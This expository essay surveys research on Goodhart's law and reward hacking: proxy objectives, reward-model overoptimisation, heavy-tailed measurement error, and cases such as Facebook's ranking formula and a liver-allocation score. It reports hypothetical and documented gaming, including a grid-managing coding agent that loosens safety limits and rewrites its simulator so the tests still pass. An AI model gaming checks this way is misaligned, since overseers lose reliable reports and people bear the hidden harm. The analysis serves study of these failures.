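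In the feed, the sensitivity of an attribute with value *sᵢ* is 1/(2*sᵢ*). At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to choose revenue and engagement. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1. As the system raises revenue and engagement beyond that point, diversity and well-being matter more than they do, and the proxy that was good at the start becomes a bad one.

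This means the designers have to act in time. Suppose they check the feed whenever revenue and engagement have each risen by half a point. They reach (5, 5, 5, 5), see that the sensitivities are equal and stop with a utility of 20. Now suppose a faster system raises each by three points between checks. At the first check, revenue and engagement are at 4, utility is 19.7, and the proxy still contains the most sensitive attributes, so the designers sensibly let it continue. At the second check, revenue and engagement are at 7 and the whole gain in utility is gone. The proxy and the designers' judgement were the same in both cases. The general result requires the robot to move slowly enough that, between checks, it can't leave the region where the current proxy is safe. During the flash crash, the selling program moved much too fast to meet this condition.

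Combining the two remedies works better than using either alone. At each step, the proxy contains only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot must leave the rest unchanged. With two attributes at a time, the feed first trades diversity for revenue until both are 5, then well-being for engagement until both are 5, and reaches the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method always converges to an optimum, given smooth functions with suitable curvature.

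For all this to work, the people in charge must know how much each attribute matters at the moment, including the ones that were too hard to measure in the first place. They must also want to change the proxy and be able to, so the robot must not be able to stop them. In the model, the designer and the people affected share one utility function, whereas Zuckerberg wouldn't accept a fix that materially lowered MSI.

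### Rewards that can never conflict

One could hope to avoid all this by finding a proxy that is simpler than the true goal but never disagrees with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined whether such proxies exist for reinforcement learning agents. They compare policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions. Let *J*₁(*π*) be the total discounted reward that policy *π* can expect under one reward function, and *J*₂(*π*) the total under another. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies *π* and *π*′ such that

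*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if moving to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room at 1. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic and 0 to the other rooms ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which reverses the owner's ranking. A proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and bedroom and 0 to the kitchen may tie two plans that the owner would distinguish, but it never reverses the owner's ranking.

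A small change in what the owner wants can make a working proxy fail. A proxy that gives 1 point for every room works if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy still ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although the owner values the pair at only 2.5.

The exceptions also depend on the robot having only eight plans, one for each set of rooms. If the robot can also choose at random, one policy could be to clean the attic with a probability of 10% and do nothing else, and another could be to always clean the kitchen. The proxy that ignores the kitchen gives the first policy 0.1 and the second 0, while the owner values them at 0.1 and 1, so the proxy that was safe with eight plans is now hackable.

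Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. Over all stochastic policies (which may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they are *equivalent* (they rank all policies in the same order) or one is *trivial* (it gives every policy the same value). A proxy that never conflicts with the true reward therefore either ranks policies just as well or cannot rank them at all.

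The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

*J*(*π*) = Σ *R*(*s*, *a*) *F^π*(*s*, *a*),

where *F^π*(*s*, *a*) is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action *a* in state *s*. Each policy is thus a point in space, and each reward function is an arrow that gives the direction of improvement. If two arrows point in different directions, one can always find a small step that goes forward along one and backward along the other. Random policies fill out the space, so there is always a policy at the end of that step. The only ways to avoid a conflict are for the arrows to point the same way or for one to have no effect.

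Narrowing the set of policies often doesn't help. The theorem still applies if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, because each set contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Potential-based shaping passes the test only because the shaped reward is equivalent to the original, not a simplification of it.

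If the agent has only a finite list of policies, a small change to one policy may not produce another on the list, and exceptions become possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in this case, every reward function has a non-trivial, non-equivalent counterpart that never conflicts with it. They gradually turn the arrow representing the reward function until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. At that point the new reward function ranks the two equally, which doesn't count as a conflict.

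*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in this proof. The result also requires that the policies' points don't all lie on one line. With two policies, for instance, a second reward function can only keep their order, reverse it or tie them. The correction is minor and the main theorem still holds. The paper also proves it by a more general method.

The finite exceptions offer designers little. They guarantee that some safe proxy exists, but not that it is easier to write down than the true reward. For a tiny world with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues listed every way a reward function could strictly rank the four deterministic policies. In each ranking, they could tie exactly one pair of policies without making all four equal, so a designer could ignore only one of the six pairwise distinctions.

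### Possible conflict and actual harm

These results are broader than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's because they don't assume scarce resources, but their conclusion is weaker. Hackability means only that the rewards rank some pair of policies differently. Skalse and colleagues stress that this is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since an agent may never come across both policies. The definition also counts harmless conflicts. An agent learning to wash dishes has presumably missed some policy that would solve climate change, which makes its reward hackable.

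Laidlaw and colleagues have proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. Under this definition, a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if fully optimising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. If the original feed is the reference, the proxy with two attributes is hackable, because utility falls from 16 to 14.1, but the proxy with three attributes is not, because utility rises to 17.3. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, both are hackable, since each ranks its own final state above (5, 5, 5, 5).

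An agent with a correct reward can still choose badly if it plans with a faulty model of the world, as the aircraft-braking software did in its simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that when all stochastic policies are allowed, a model that differs from reality in any way that affects the ranking of policies must reverse the order of some pair. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that it avoids such a reversal. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's predicted chances are off by at most *δ* at each step, the two policies in a reversed pair can't differ by more than about *δ*/(1 − *γ*)² both in the model and in reality. With an error of 0.001, this limit is 0.1 points out of a possible 10 when the discount factor *γ* is 0.9, and it rises to 10 points out of a possible 100 when the agent plans further ahead, with *γ* at 0.99.

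### How much a safe objective would have to contain

None of this shows the harm would be severe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to identify when it would be in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. A designer can use such an objective to reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but the agent is then free to use methods nobody would have approved.

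Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the world or human preferences will mostly achieve nothing, like a robot with an untrained controller that falls over and lies there. They call the best average result of such behaviour the *contemporary value*, and think of it as how things stood before anyone deployed the agent. An agent that understands the world perfectly but optimises a goal unrelated to human preferences is far more dangerous, because it can rearrange the world to suit that goal. The best average result in this case is the *primordial value*, which they take to be close to zero. A catastrophe is a result below some safety threshold between these two values, which means the agent has done much worse than if it had been useless.

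They then ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain to keep a highly capable agent above the threshold. Let *V* be the threshold and *q* the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Let *p* be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. Then

bits needed ≥ (1/*p*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*q*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *q*))].

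The part in square brackets grows as a safe outcome becomes harder to pick out. The factor 1/*p* is there because the agent may not be able to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly.

If *V* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a small file, but designers who supplied it by picking the better of two options would need at least 4 billion comparisons, because each choice gives at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for an agent that maintains a company's software, where describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes. But nobody has measured *p* or *q* for a real system, and if safe outcomes are common, picking out *some* safe outcome takes far less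 information than describing one in full.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can't infer how good one outcome is from how good another is. This is plainly false of human preferences, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which the agent knows that outcomes come in groups whose members are equally good. They argue that the number of bits may still be enormous, because similar outcomes should be about equally easy to reach.

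That argument looks weak for the groups that matter most, such as the group of outcomes in which life goes on much as before. Each exact version of such a future is very unlikely to be attainable, but an agent can almost always bring about one of them by doing very little. For this group *p* would be close to 1, and the bound would shrink to a few bits in the example above. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work, and whether their conclusion applies to real systems depends heavily on it.

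### Catastrophe from competence

In this model, an incompetent agent is safe. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. An agent that writes random code would struggle to get a single change accepted. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, a very capable agent would loosen the safety limits that trigger them and rewrite the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes would reduce the number of outages until the grid failed.

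The paper also proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. Let *P*₀ spread its choices evenly over the best uninformed policies. Instead of simply maximising the proxy, the agent chooses a distribution over policies, *P*, that maximises

*λ* × (expected proxy reward) − (distance of *P* from *P*₀),

where distance is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ and *λ* is the optimisation pressure. When *λ* is near zero, the agent behaves as if it knew nothing. When *λ* is very large, it pursues the proxy at any cost. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can beat the contemporary value at some level of pressure in between. This is the same rise and fall as in the four-attribute feed. Like the feed, it gives no way of finding the right level without knowing the true goal.

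Marklund and colleagues accept that most recorded reward hacking has been benign and that designers can usually fix it by changing the objective. They argue that this isn't reassuring, because a designer can rule out any one failure after seeing it but can't list all the others. The record fits their theory, which predicts that weak agents do little harm. But it would look the same if the theory were wrong and capable agents were easy to correct, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

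Their theorem applies to a proxy that designers set before the agent learns about the world, and they leave open whether continually updating the proxy would prevent a catastrophe. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, updating works if it is fast enough, but the people updating the proxy can see the true state of the world. The operators of the electricity grid would instead rely on a simulator that the agent had rewritten.

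## How selecting hard on an imperfect measure can backfire

A measure that accounts for everything that matters can still mislead if it contains errors. Suppose a grant agency receives 10,000 proposals whose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Its reviewers score 99% of them perfectly, but a clerical error adds 100 points to the scores of the other 1%, which are on average no better or worse than the rest. The agency then funds the proposals with the highest scores.

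| Proposals funded | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| All | 50 |
| Top half | 74.7 |
| Top 10% | 90.9 |
| Top 2% | 74.7 |
| Top 1% | 50 |

Being choosier helps until the agency funds only the top 10%. Beyond that, the 100 wrongly scored proposals make up a growing share of the winners. When the agency funds only 100 proposals, it funds exactly those 100 and would do as well by choosing proposals at random. Yet the score's correlation with true quality is about 0.95, which is good by ordinary standards. No applicant cheated, and the procedure simply sorts proposals without any learning.

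### Why rare, large errors matter most

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when this happens. They write the measure as

*M* = *G* + *ξ*,

where *G* is the true score and *ξ* is an error that doesn't depend on *G*. They keep only the candidates with the highest values of *M* and ask what happens to *G* as the selection gets stricter. The answer depends on the *tail* of the errors, which is how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

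Errors that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, are almost never huge. Exponential errors become rarer by a fixed factor with each extra point of error. Power-law errors become rarer by a fixed factor only with each doubling of the error, so enormous errors occasionally occur.

Suppose two candidates have true scores of 1 and 0, and each can reach the pass mark only if the measurement error is in their favor. The table shows how many times more likely the better candidate is to pass.

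| Pass mark | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 14,800 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

(The normal errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the exponential errors have a mean of 1, and the chance of a power-law error above *x* is 1/*x*³ for any *x* above 1.)

If measurement errors are normally distributed, raising the pass mark increasingly favours the better of two candidates. With exponential errors, raising the mark cuts both candidates' chances by the same factor, so the mix of people who pass stays the same. With power-law errors, anyone who passes a very high mark almost certainly had a huge error, and the worse candidate is nearly as likely to have one as the better.

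If the true scores and the errors are both normally distributed, stricter selection always raises the average true score. When the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the true score, the true scores of the top half average 0.72 standard deviations above the mean, those of the top 1% average 2.40 and those of the top 0.1% average 3.03. A perfect measure would give 0.80, 2.67 and 3.37, so selecting on the imperfect one achieves 90% of the possible gain however strict the selection is.

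If the true scores have an upper limit and the errors are exponential, the average true score of those selected rises as selection gets stricter, then stays level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law because further selection doesn't help but does no harm. With power-law errors, the average rises and then falls sharply, and among the top scorers a higher measured score goes with a lower true one. They call this a strong Goodhart's law. The average falls back to what picking at random would give, but no lower.

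When the true scores and the errors both follow power laws, the result of selecting hard depends on which has the heavier tail. If the true scores do, the highest scorers really are exceptional, and the measure becomes almost perfect at the top. If the errors have a much heavier tail, selecting hard on the measure works against the goal.

Selection can do worse than random choice if the measure's errors depend on the true score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance for good and bad options, but have slightly heavier tails for the worst options. As selection gets stricter, the average true score of the selected options falls without limit. An investor who always buys last year's best-performing fund faces a similar problem if the worst managers also take the biggest risks.

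### A rule of thumb and its limits

For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how strict a selection should be. If the measure has a correlation of *ρ* with the goal, the selected fraction should be no smaller than

√(1/*ρ*² − 1).

A correlation of 0.9 is therefore high enough to safely select roughly the top half, and 0.99 is high enough for the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The hospital that automatically referred the top 3% of its patients for extra care would have needed about 0.9996, which hardly any measure of human health can reach.

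The rule is too cautious in many cases. If the errors are normal and the correlation is 0.99, the same paper's approximation implies that the measure remains informative until selection reaches about one candidate in 50 billion. In one of the paper's examples with two power laws, harder selection starts to work against the goal only at about one in 4 million, but following the rule would mean stopping at one in 256. With its correlation of 0.95, the grant agency would have to fund at least the top 34% under the rule, for an average quality of 82. It could have had an average of 91 by funding the top 10%.

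A designer who knows only the correlation can't tell which of these cases applies. Correlation is an average over all the candidates, so rare errors barely affect it until someone selects for them. To find out whether the highest scorers are affected, someone has to check a good number of them against the true goal. That takes a lot of work, and the grant agency, confident in its correlation of 0.95, might never think to do it.

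The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful for several of the systems described earlier. The health-risk score's errors, for example, were systematic, and the harm they did didn't depend on a heavy tail.

### A recommender that misjudged its users

El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that heavy-tailed errors are especially likely when a system changes the people it serves, and illustrate this with a simulated recommender. Each item of content is a number, and the simulated user's natural taste is 0.2. The recommender starts at 0. After each item, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the recommender moves that way by *ω*/*t*, where *t* is the round number and *ω* is a fixed step size. The recommender has no other parameters, so anyone could read the whole program in a few seconds.

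The user's taste drifts towards what they have already seen. At any moment, it is a weighted average of their natural taste and all past items, and a lower weight on natural taste means the content is more habit-forming. The designers set this weight to 50 in their test, but the real weight is 5. After 50 items, natural taste therefore makes up half of the user's taste in the test, but only one-eleventh in reality.

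The simulation ran 100,000 versions of the recommender with different step sizes and scored each one over 100 rounds by how closely the items matched the user's taste at the time. Test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the best test score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986. The best true score was 56,539, so a designer who deployed the test winner would have got less than 2% of it.

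The size of that gap is partly due to the scoring formula. An item that misses the user's taste by 0.1 scores about 100 points, one that misses by 0.01 scores about 9,000, and a perfect match scores 100,000. A few near-perfect matches can therefore determine a version's total, and a small mistake about the user can remove them. A less steep formula would probably have produced a smaller gap.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that the example is not "compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice". They claim only that it shows one can't rule out dangerous overoptimisation, especially when a system's output feeds back into its input. Their caution seems right. The simulation does show that a test based on fixed assumptions about users can select a terrible recommender even when every line of the recommender is known, because reading the code would not reveal a mistake about the user.

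### A measured rise and fall

Researchers had often seen language models get worse when trained too hard on a proxy, but few had measured the effect carefully, because that takes a great many human judgements. Companies usually train a chatbot with a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they would prefer. The reward model is the proxy for the true goal, which is what people really think of the answers.

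Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with another reward model. They defined the scores of this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise for a proxy as hard as they liked and check the gold score at every step.

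They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters writes *n* answers to a question, and the program returns the one that the proxy scores highest. In the other method, reinforcement learning, the language model's own parameters change so that it writes higher-scoring answers. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the answers from the original model's by *d*, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For best-of-n,

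*d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. The curves that fit best were

best-of-n: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*),

where *R* is the gain in the gold score, and *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. Roughly, *α* describes how useful the proxy is at first, and *β* how quickly it goes wrong. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and is back to zero at twice that distance. The other curve peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1) and is back to zero about 2.7 times as far out.

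With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the best-of-n curve gives the following gains.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

The first ten answers bring most of the benefit. The decline after the peak is slow because *d* grows slowly with *n*, and someone who stopped at 1,000 might mistake the small drop for noise. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, then found that it predicted the results well up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it after seeing all the results.

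Larger proxies did better, with a smaller *β*, and so did proxies trained on more comparisons. Proxies of any size were hardly better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from the process because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

### What the fall does and doesn't reveal

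Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues prove that, if the true scores and errors are independent and both normally distributed, the expected true score rises steadily with the proxy score, as in the first column of the pass-mark table. Either the proxies' errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution, or they weren't independent of quality.

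The researchers attribute the backfiring mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then finds answers longer than any in that data, for which the rule no longer holds. The researchers also note a resemblance to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes.

Best-of-n only sorts outputs by their proxy scores and picks the top one, which a person could do by hand, so the true score can fall without the optimiser having a hidden goal. But like OpenAI's boat example, this experiment isn't a clean counterexample to the claim about opacity, because both the proxy and the language model are opaque.

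The gold model is also a limited stand-in for the truth. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and its proxy score was much higher but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model but leaves out any gap between the gold model and people, which Gao and colleagues call their main limitation. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that can.

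The pattern doesn't depend on a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied three newer methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. They used models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Quality again rose and then fell. When they let the models move far from the starting point, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic did about as well, so the curve's exact shape may not mean much.

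### How much pressure the data can support

If a proxy trained on more comparisons can withstand more pressure, a developer needs to know how much more. The 2022 experiments gave no clean answer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a study from September 2026, propose one. Let *M* be the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* the optimisation budget, which is the largest *d*² that the developer allows. The achievable gain then grows roughly as

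√min(ln *M*, *K*).

Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. The researchers derive this from a simple model in which the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. If a fraction *p* of all answers is relevant to a given question, then no method can gain more than

*σ*√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The data limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and the developer has learned nothing about any others. The developer can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2*M*, and the expected maximum of *N* normal draws grows only as about *σ*√(2 ln *N*). Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons that achieves the same rate of growth, so the limit is close to what is possible.

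Each additional comparison therefore helps much less as data accumulates. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(ln *M*) by only 40%. The budget should grow with ln *M*. In best-of-n sampling, *K* is about ln *n* − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing from about ten times as many answers. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

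To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score it could reach on 128 new questions with up to 8,192 answers each. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. It still explained about 95% or 96% when random noise had changed a third of the labels.

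Those percentages are much stronger evidence that gains flatten out than that they follow this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, the researchers fitted a curve with two adjustable numbers to ten points, and many smooth, flattening curves would fit those points well. Plain ln *M* explained 99.0% there, against 99.2% for its square root, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The square root did fit better for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

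The experiments also found each peak by looking at the gold scores. A developer whose true goal is to satisfy real people would have to ask many of them to find the peak. The formula gives an upper limit on the gain at the best setting but doesn't predict how far the true score falls beyond that setting. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human judges and with full training of a language model to future work.

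### Why the true reward turns down

Training an agent can go wrong in the same way as selecting from a list, but for agents there is also a geometric explanation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) starts from Skalse and colleagues' picture of policies as points and reward functions as arrows. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. Training moves the agent through the shape in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, and then the agent has to slide along that side.

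In an invented example, a shop assistant program can give up to 5 useful answers and make up to 12 sales pitches an hour. The shop's proxy awards 2 points for each answer and 1 for each pitch. Customers also gain 2 points from each answer, but they lose 1 from each pitch. The proxy rises fastest if the program adds two answers for every pitch, which also benefits customers. At 5 answers and 2.5 pitches an hour, the proxy is 12.5 and the customers' total is 7.5. The program can't give any more answers, so it can raise the proxy further only by adding pitches. At 12 pitches, the proxy has reached 22 and the customers' total has fallen to −2.

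The proxy hasn't changed, and at the start it pointed in a fairly good direction, 53 degrees from what customers wanted. The two scores rose together only while the program could still do more of what both rewarded. Once the program hits a limit, its direction changes, and each further limit brings another chance that the new direction is a bad one. This is less likely when the angle between the proxy and what customers want is smaller.

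Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimizing an imperfect reward backfires in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly chosen rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 runs. The share could be higher or lower for rewards that people design carefully. The researchers computed the policies with value iteration, an exact method that works through a table of states, so these failures didn't depend on a neural network.

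### Stopping early and what it costs

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. The designers first estimate *θ*, the largest angle they think could separate the proxy from the true reward. During training, they track how much proxy reward the agent gains per unit of distance it moves. They stop when this rate falls below sin *θ* times its highest possible value. If the actual angle is no larger than *θ*, the true reward can't have started to fall.

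In the shop example, the rate is √5, or about 2.24, until the program runs out of answers to give, and 1 after that. If the designers know that the angle is 53 degrees, they stop the program when the rate drops below a threshold of 0.8 × 2.24, or 1.79. The program then stops at 5 answers and 2.5 pitches, the best point for customers on its path. If the designers wrongly believe that the angle is at most 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.77, and the program makes all 12 pitches.

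The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but the agents lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. They lost this much because the rule has to stop optimisation as soon as *any* true reward within the angle might fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. Karwowski and colleagues accept that the rule can do worse than optimising the proxy, and recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. A company competing for users would find it hard to give up that much performance to prevent a fall that happens in about a fifth of cases.

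*θ* may also be hard to find. The researchers suggest estimating it from how the designers learned the reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. Both methods require evidence about the true goal from outside the proxy.

### Training against a set of possible goals

Instead of stopping training early, designers can train an agent to do reasonably well on every reward that the proxy might stand for. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, in which the proxy has a correlation of *r* with the true reward when the agent follows a trusted reference policy. Many rewards have that correlation with the proxy. Training repeatedly selects the one on which the agent does worst and adjusts the agent to do better on it.

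The opponent's best choice has an exact formula, and this gives a guarantee. Let *P* be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, and let *χ*² measure how far its behaviour has moved from that policy. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

*rP* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*χ*² − *P*²).

Suppose that *r* is 0.9 and the agent gains one standard deviation on the proxy. If its behaviour changed only modestly, so that *χ*² is 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.46. If *χ*² is 10, the true reward may have fallen despite the same gain on the proxy, and the formula guarantees only that any fall was no more than 0.41.

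The guarantee covers only situations that the reference policy sometimes encounters. In other situations, the true reward could be anything, regardless of the correlation. The grant agency had a similar problem, since it could infer almost nothing about the few proposals at the top from a high correlation across all of them.

Liu and colleagues tried the method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, tomato watering and the training of a language model. It beat the earlier method of Laidlaw and colleagues on worst-case reward, as one would expect because it trains for that, and was competitive on the true reward. The designers also have to supply *r*. The researchers tried several values in each simulation and kept the one with the best worst-case result, choosing values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Choosing *r* this way doesn't show that it is the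 real correlation.

One version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as infections or lockdown strictness, and reports the weights that would hurt the agent most. Designers can read these weights to see where their proxy is most vulnerable, although the agent itself is still a neural network. This version's advantage shrank when the researchers judged it by features that it hadn't seen in training. In the pandemic simulation, for example, the true reward accounted for political damage that the proxy left out, and designers can't use a list of weights to find problems with features that aren't on it.

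## What the cases share, where they differ, and what they show about opacity

In all seven main cases, the owners knew the objective because they had written or chosen it, and they knew the procedure used to pursue it. The owners differed in how much else they understood before they started.

| System | Objective | Procedure | Learned parameters | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's racing boat | Known | Known | Probably unreadable | Unforeseen |
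| GenProg, the software repairer | Known | Known | None | Unforeseen |
| Facebook's points formula | Known | Known | Mostly unreadable | An employee raised the risk before launch |
| Twitter's ranking formula | Known | Known | Mostly unreadable | Unclear |
| Health-risk score | Known | Known | Not public | Unforeseen |
| Liver-transplant score | Known | Known | Published | A patient group gave a warning three years early |
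| Selling program | Known | Known | None | Apparently unforeseen |

For the two feeds, "mostly unreadable" refers to the prediction models and not to the weights.

| System | What it optimised | What the measure left out | Who noticed | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing boat | Points for hitting targets | Finishing the race | The researchers | OpenAI suggested imitation or human ratings |
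| GenProg | Tests passed | Whether the program did its job | The researchers, after a run of perfect scores | New scoring rules or a ban on some behaviour |
| Facebook | Weighted predictions of responses | Whether people valued the responses | Employees, then users and political parties | Lower weights, in stages, from 2018 to 2020 |
| Twitter | Weighted predictions of responses | Whether readers wanted the posts | Outside researchers | A smaller weight for replies (27 in 2023, 5 in 2026) |
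| Health-risk score | Predicted cost | Illness that never produced a bill | Outside researchers | A new label, which removed 84% of the gap in illness |
| Liver score | Extra life within five years | Life after five years | A patient group, then researchers and reporters | A new scheme, still in preparation |
| Selling program | A fixed share of recent trading | Price and the supply of buyers | The whole market, within minutes | An automatic pause, then similar halts for shares |

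Every owner knew the objective and the procedure, so that knowledge can't explain why some faults lasted an afternoon and others lasted years. Readable parameters don't explain the difference either. The liver score is the only one of the seven with published learned coefficients, and it has ranked young patients low since 2018. The health-risk score's coefficients weren't public, but its developer was working on a repair soon after the researchers contacted it.

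Repairs seem to have been quickest where the owner wanted the same thing as the critics and could change the program without asking anyone. These seven cases are not a random sample, so the pattern is only suggestive.

### Four kinds of failure

The most common fault is a missing quantity. The boat's score gave no points for finishing, the liver score gave no credit for a sixth year of life, and the selling program's rules did not include price. The Edinburgh researchers found the liver score's effect by running the formula on patients' records, some from as early as 2002, and the transplant service could have done the same before the launch. It could also have caught the error about cancer by running one patient's data through both sets of models. The boat's loop was harder to predict from its score alone.

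The health-risk score had a mistaken label, which calculations on the formula alone would not have exposed. Finding the mistake required comparing bills with illness, but hospitals already had records of both, so someone could have made the comparison before the score was in use.

In a feedback loop, the arithmetic is easy but the inputs are hard to get. Multiplying the two booksellers' pricing ratios takes a few seconds, but each seller knew only its own. Each could have worked out the other's by watching its prices for a few days. The fund that sold 75,000 contracts was in a worse position because it knew its own 9% target but not how often other traders would resell each contract, and that rate could change from minute to minute.

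The remaining kind is a proxy that benefits its owner at other people's expense. Facebook's formula is the most likely example, although the evidence is mixed. An employee predicted the direction of the effect from the weights alone, but the company had to watch what publishers and political parties did over the following months to learn how large the effect was.

*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI, sorts most harms by what a technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions. It has a separate group for harms that no single institution is mainly responsible for. The flash crash arguably belongs in that group, while the health-risk score plainly did not serve its creators' intentions. Where Facebook belongs depends on whether one thinks the company wanted friendly conversation or conversation of any kind.

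None of the seven cases clearly shows the statistical failure that El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied, in which strict selection picks out rare, enormous errors. Facebook's billion-point posts come closest, because a rule that worked well on ordinary scores failed on a handful of extreme ones.

### Whether harmful optimisation needs opacity

The liver score shows most clearly that a system can optimise for something harmful without being opaque. NHS Blood and Transplant chose the objective, knew the procedure and published the coefficients, and the computer did what the formula specified. Yet many young patients had to be far more ill than older ones to reach the same rank.

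One could deny that this was harm, because every liver a young patient missed went to someone else, who may have been closer to death. The cancer error is harder to excuse that way, because it came from a faulty prediction rather than a choice about whom to help.

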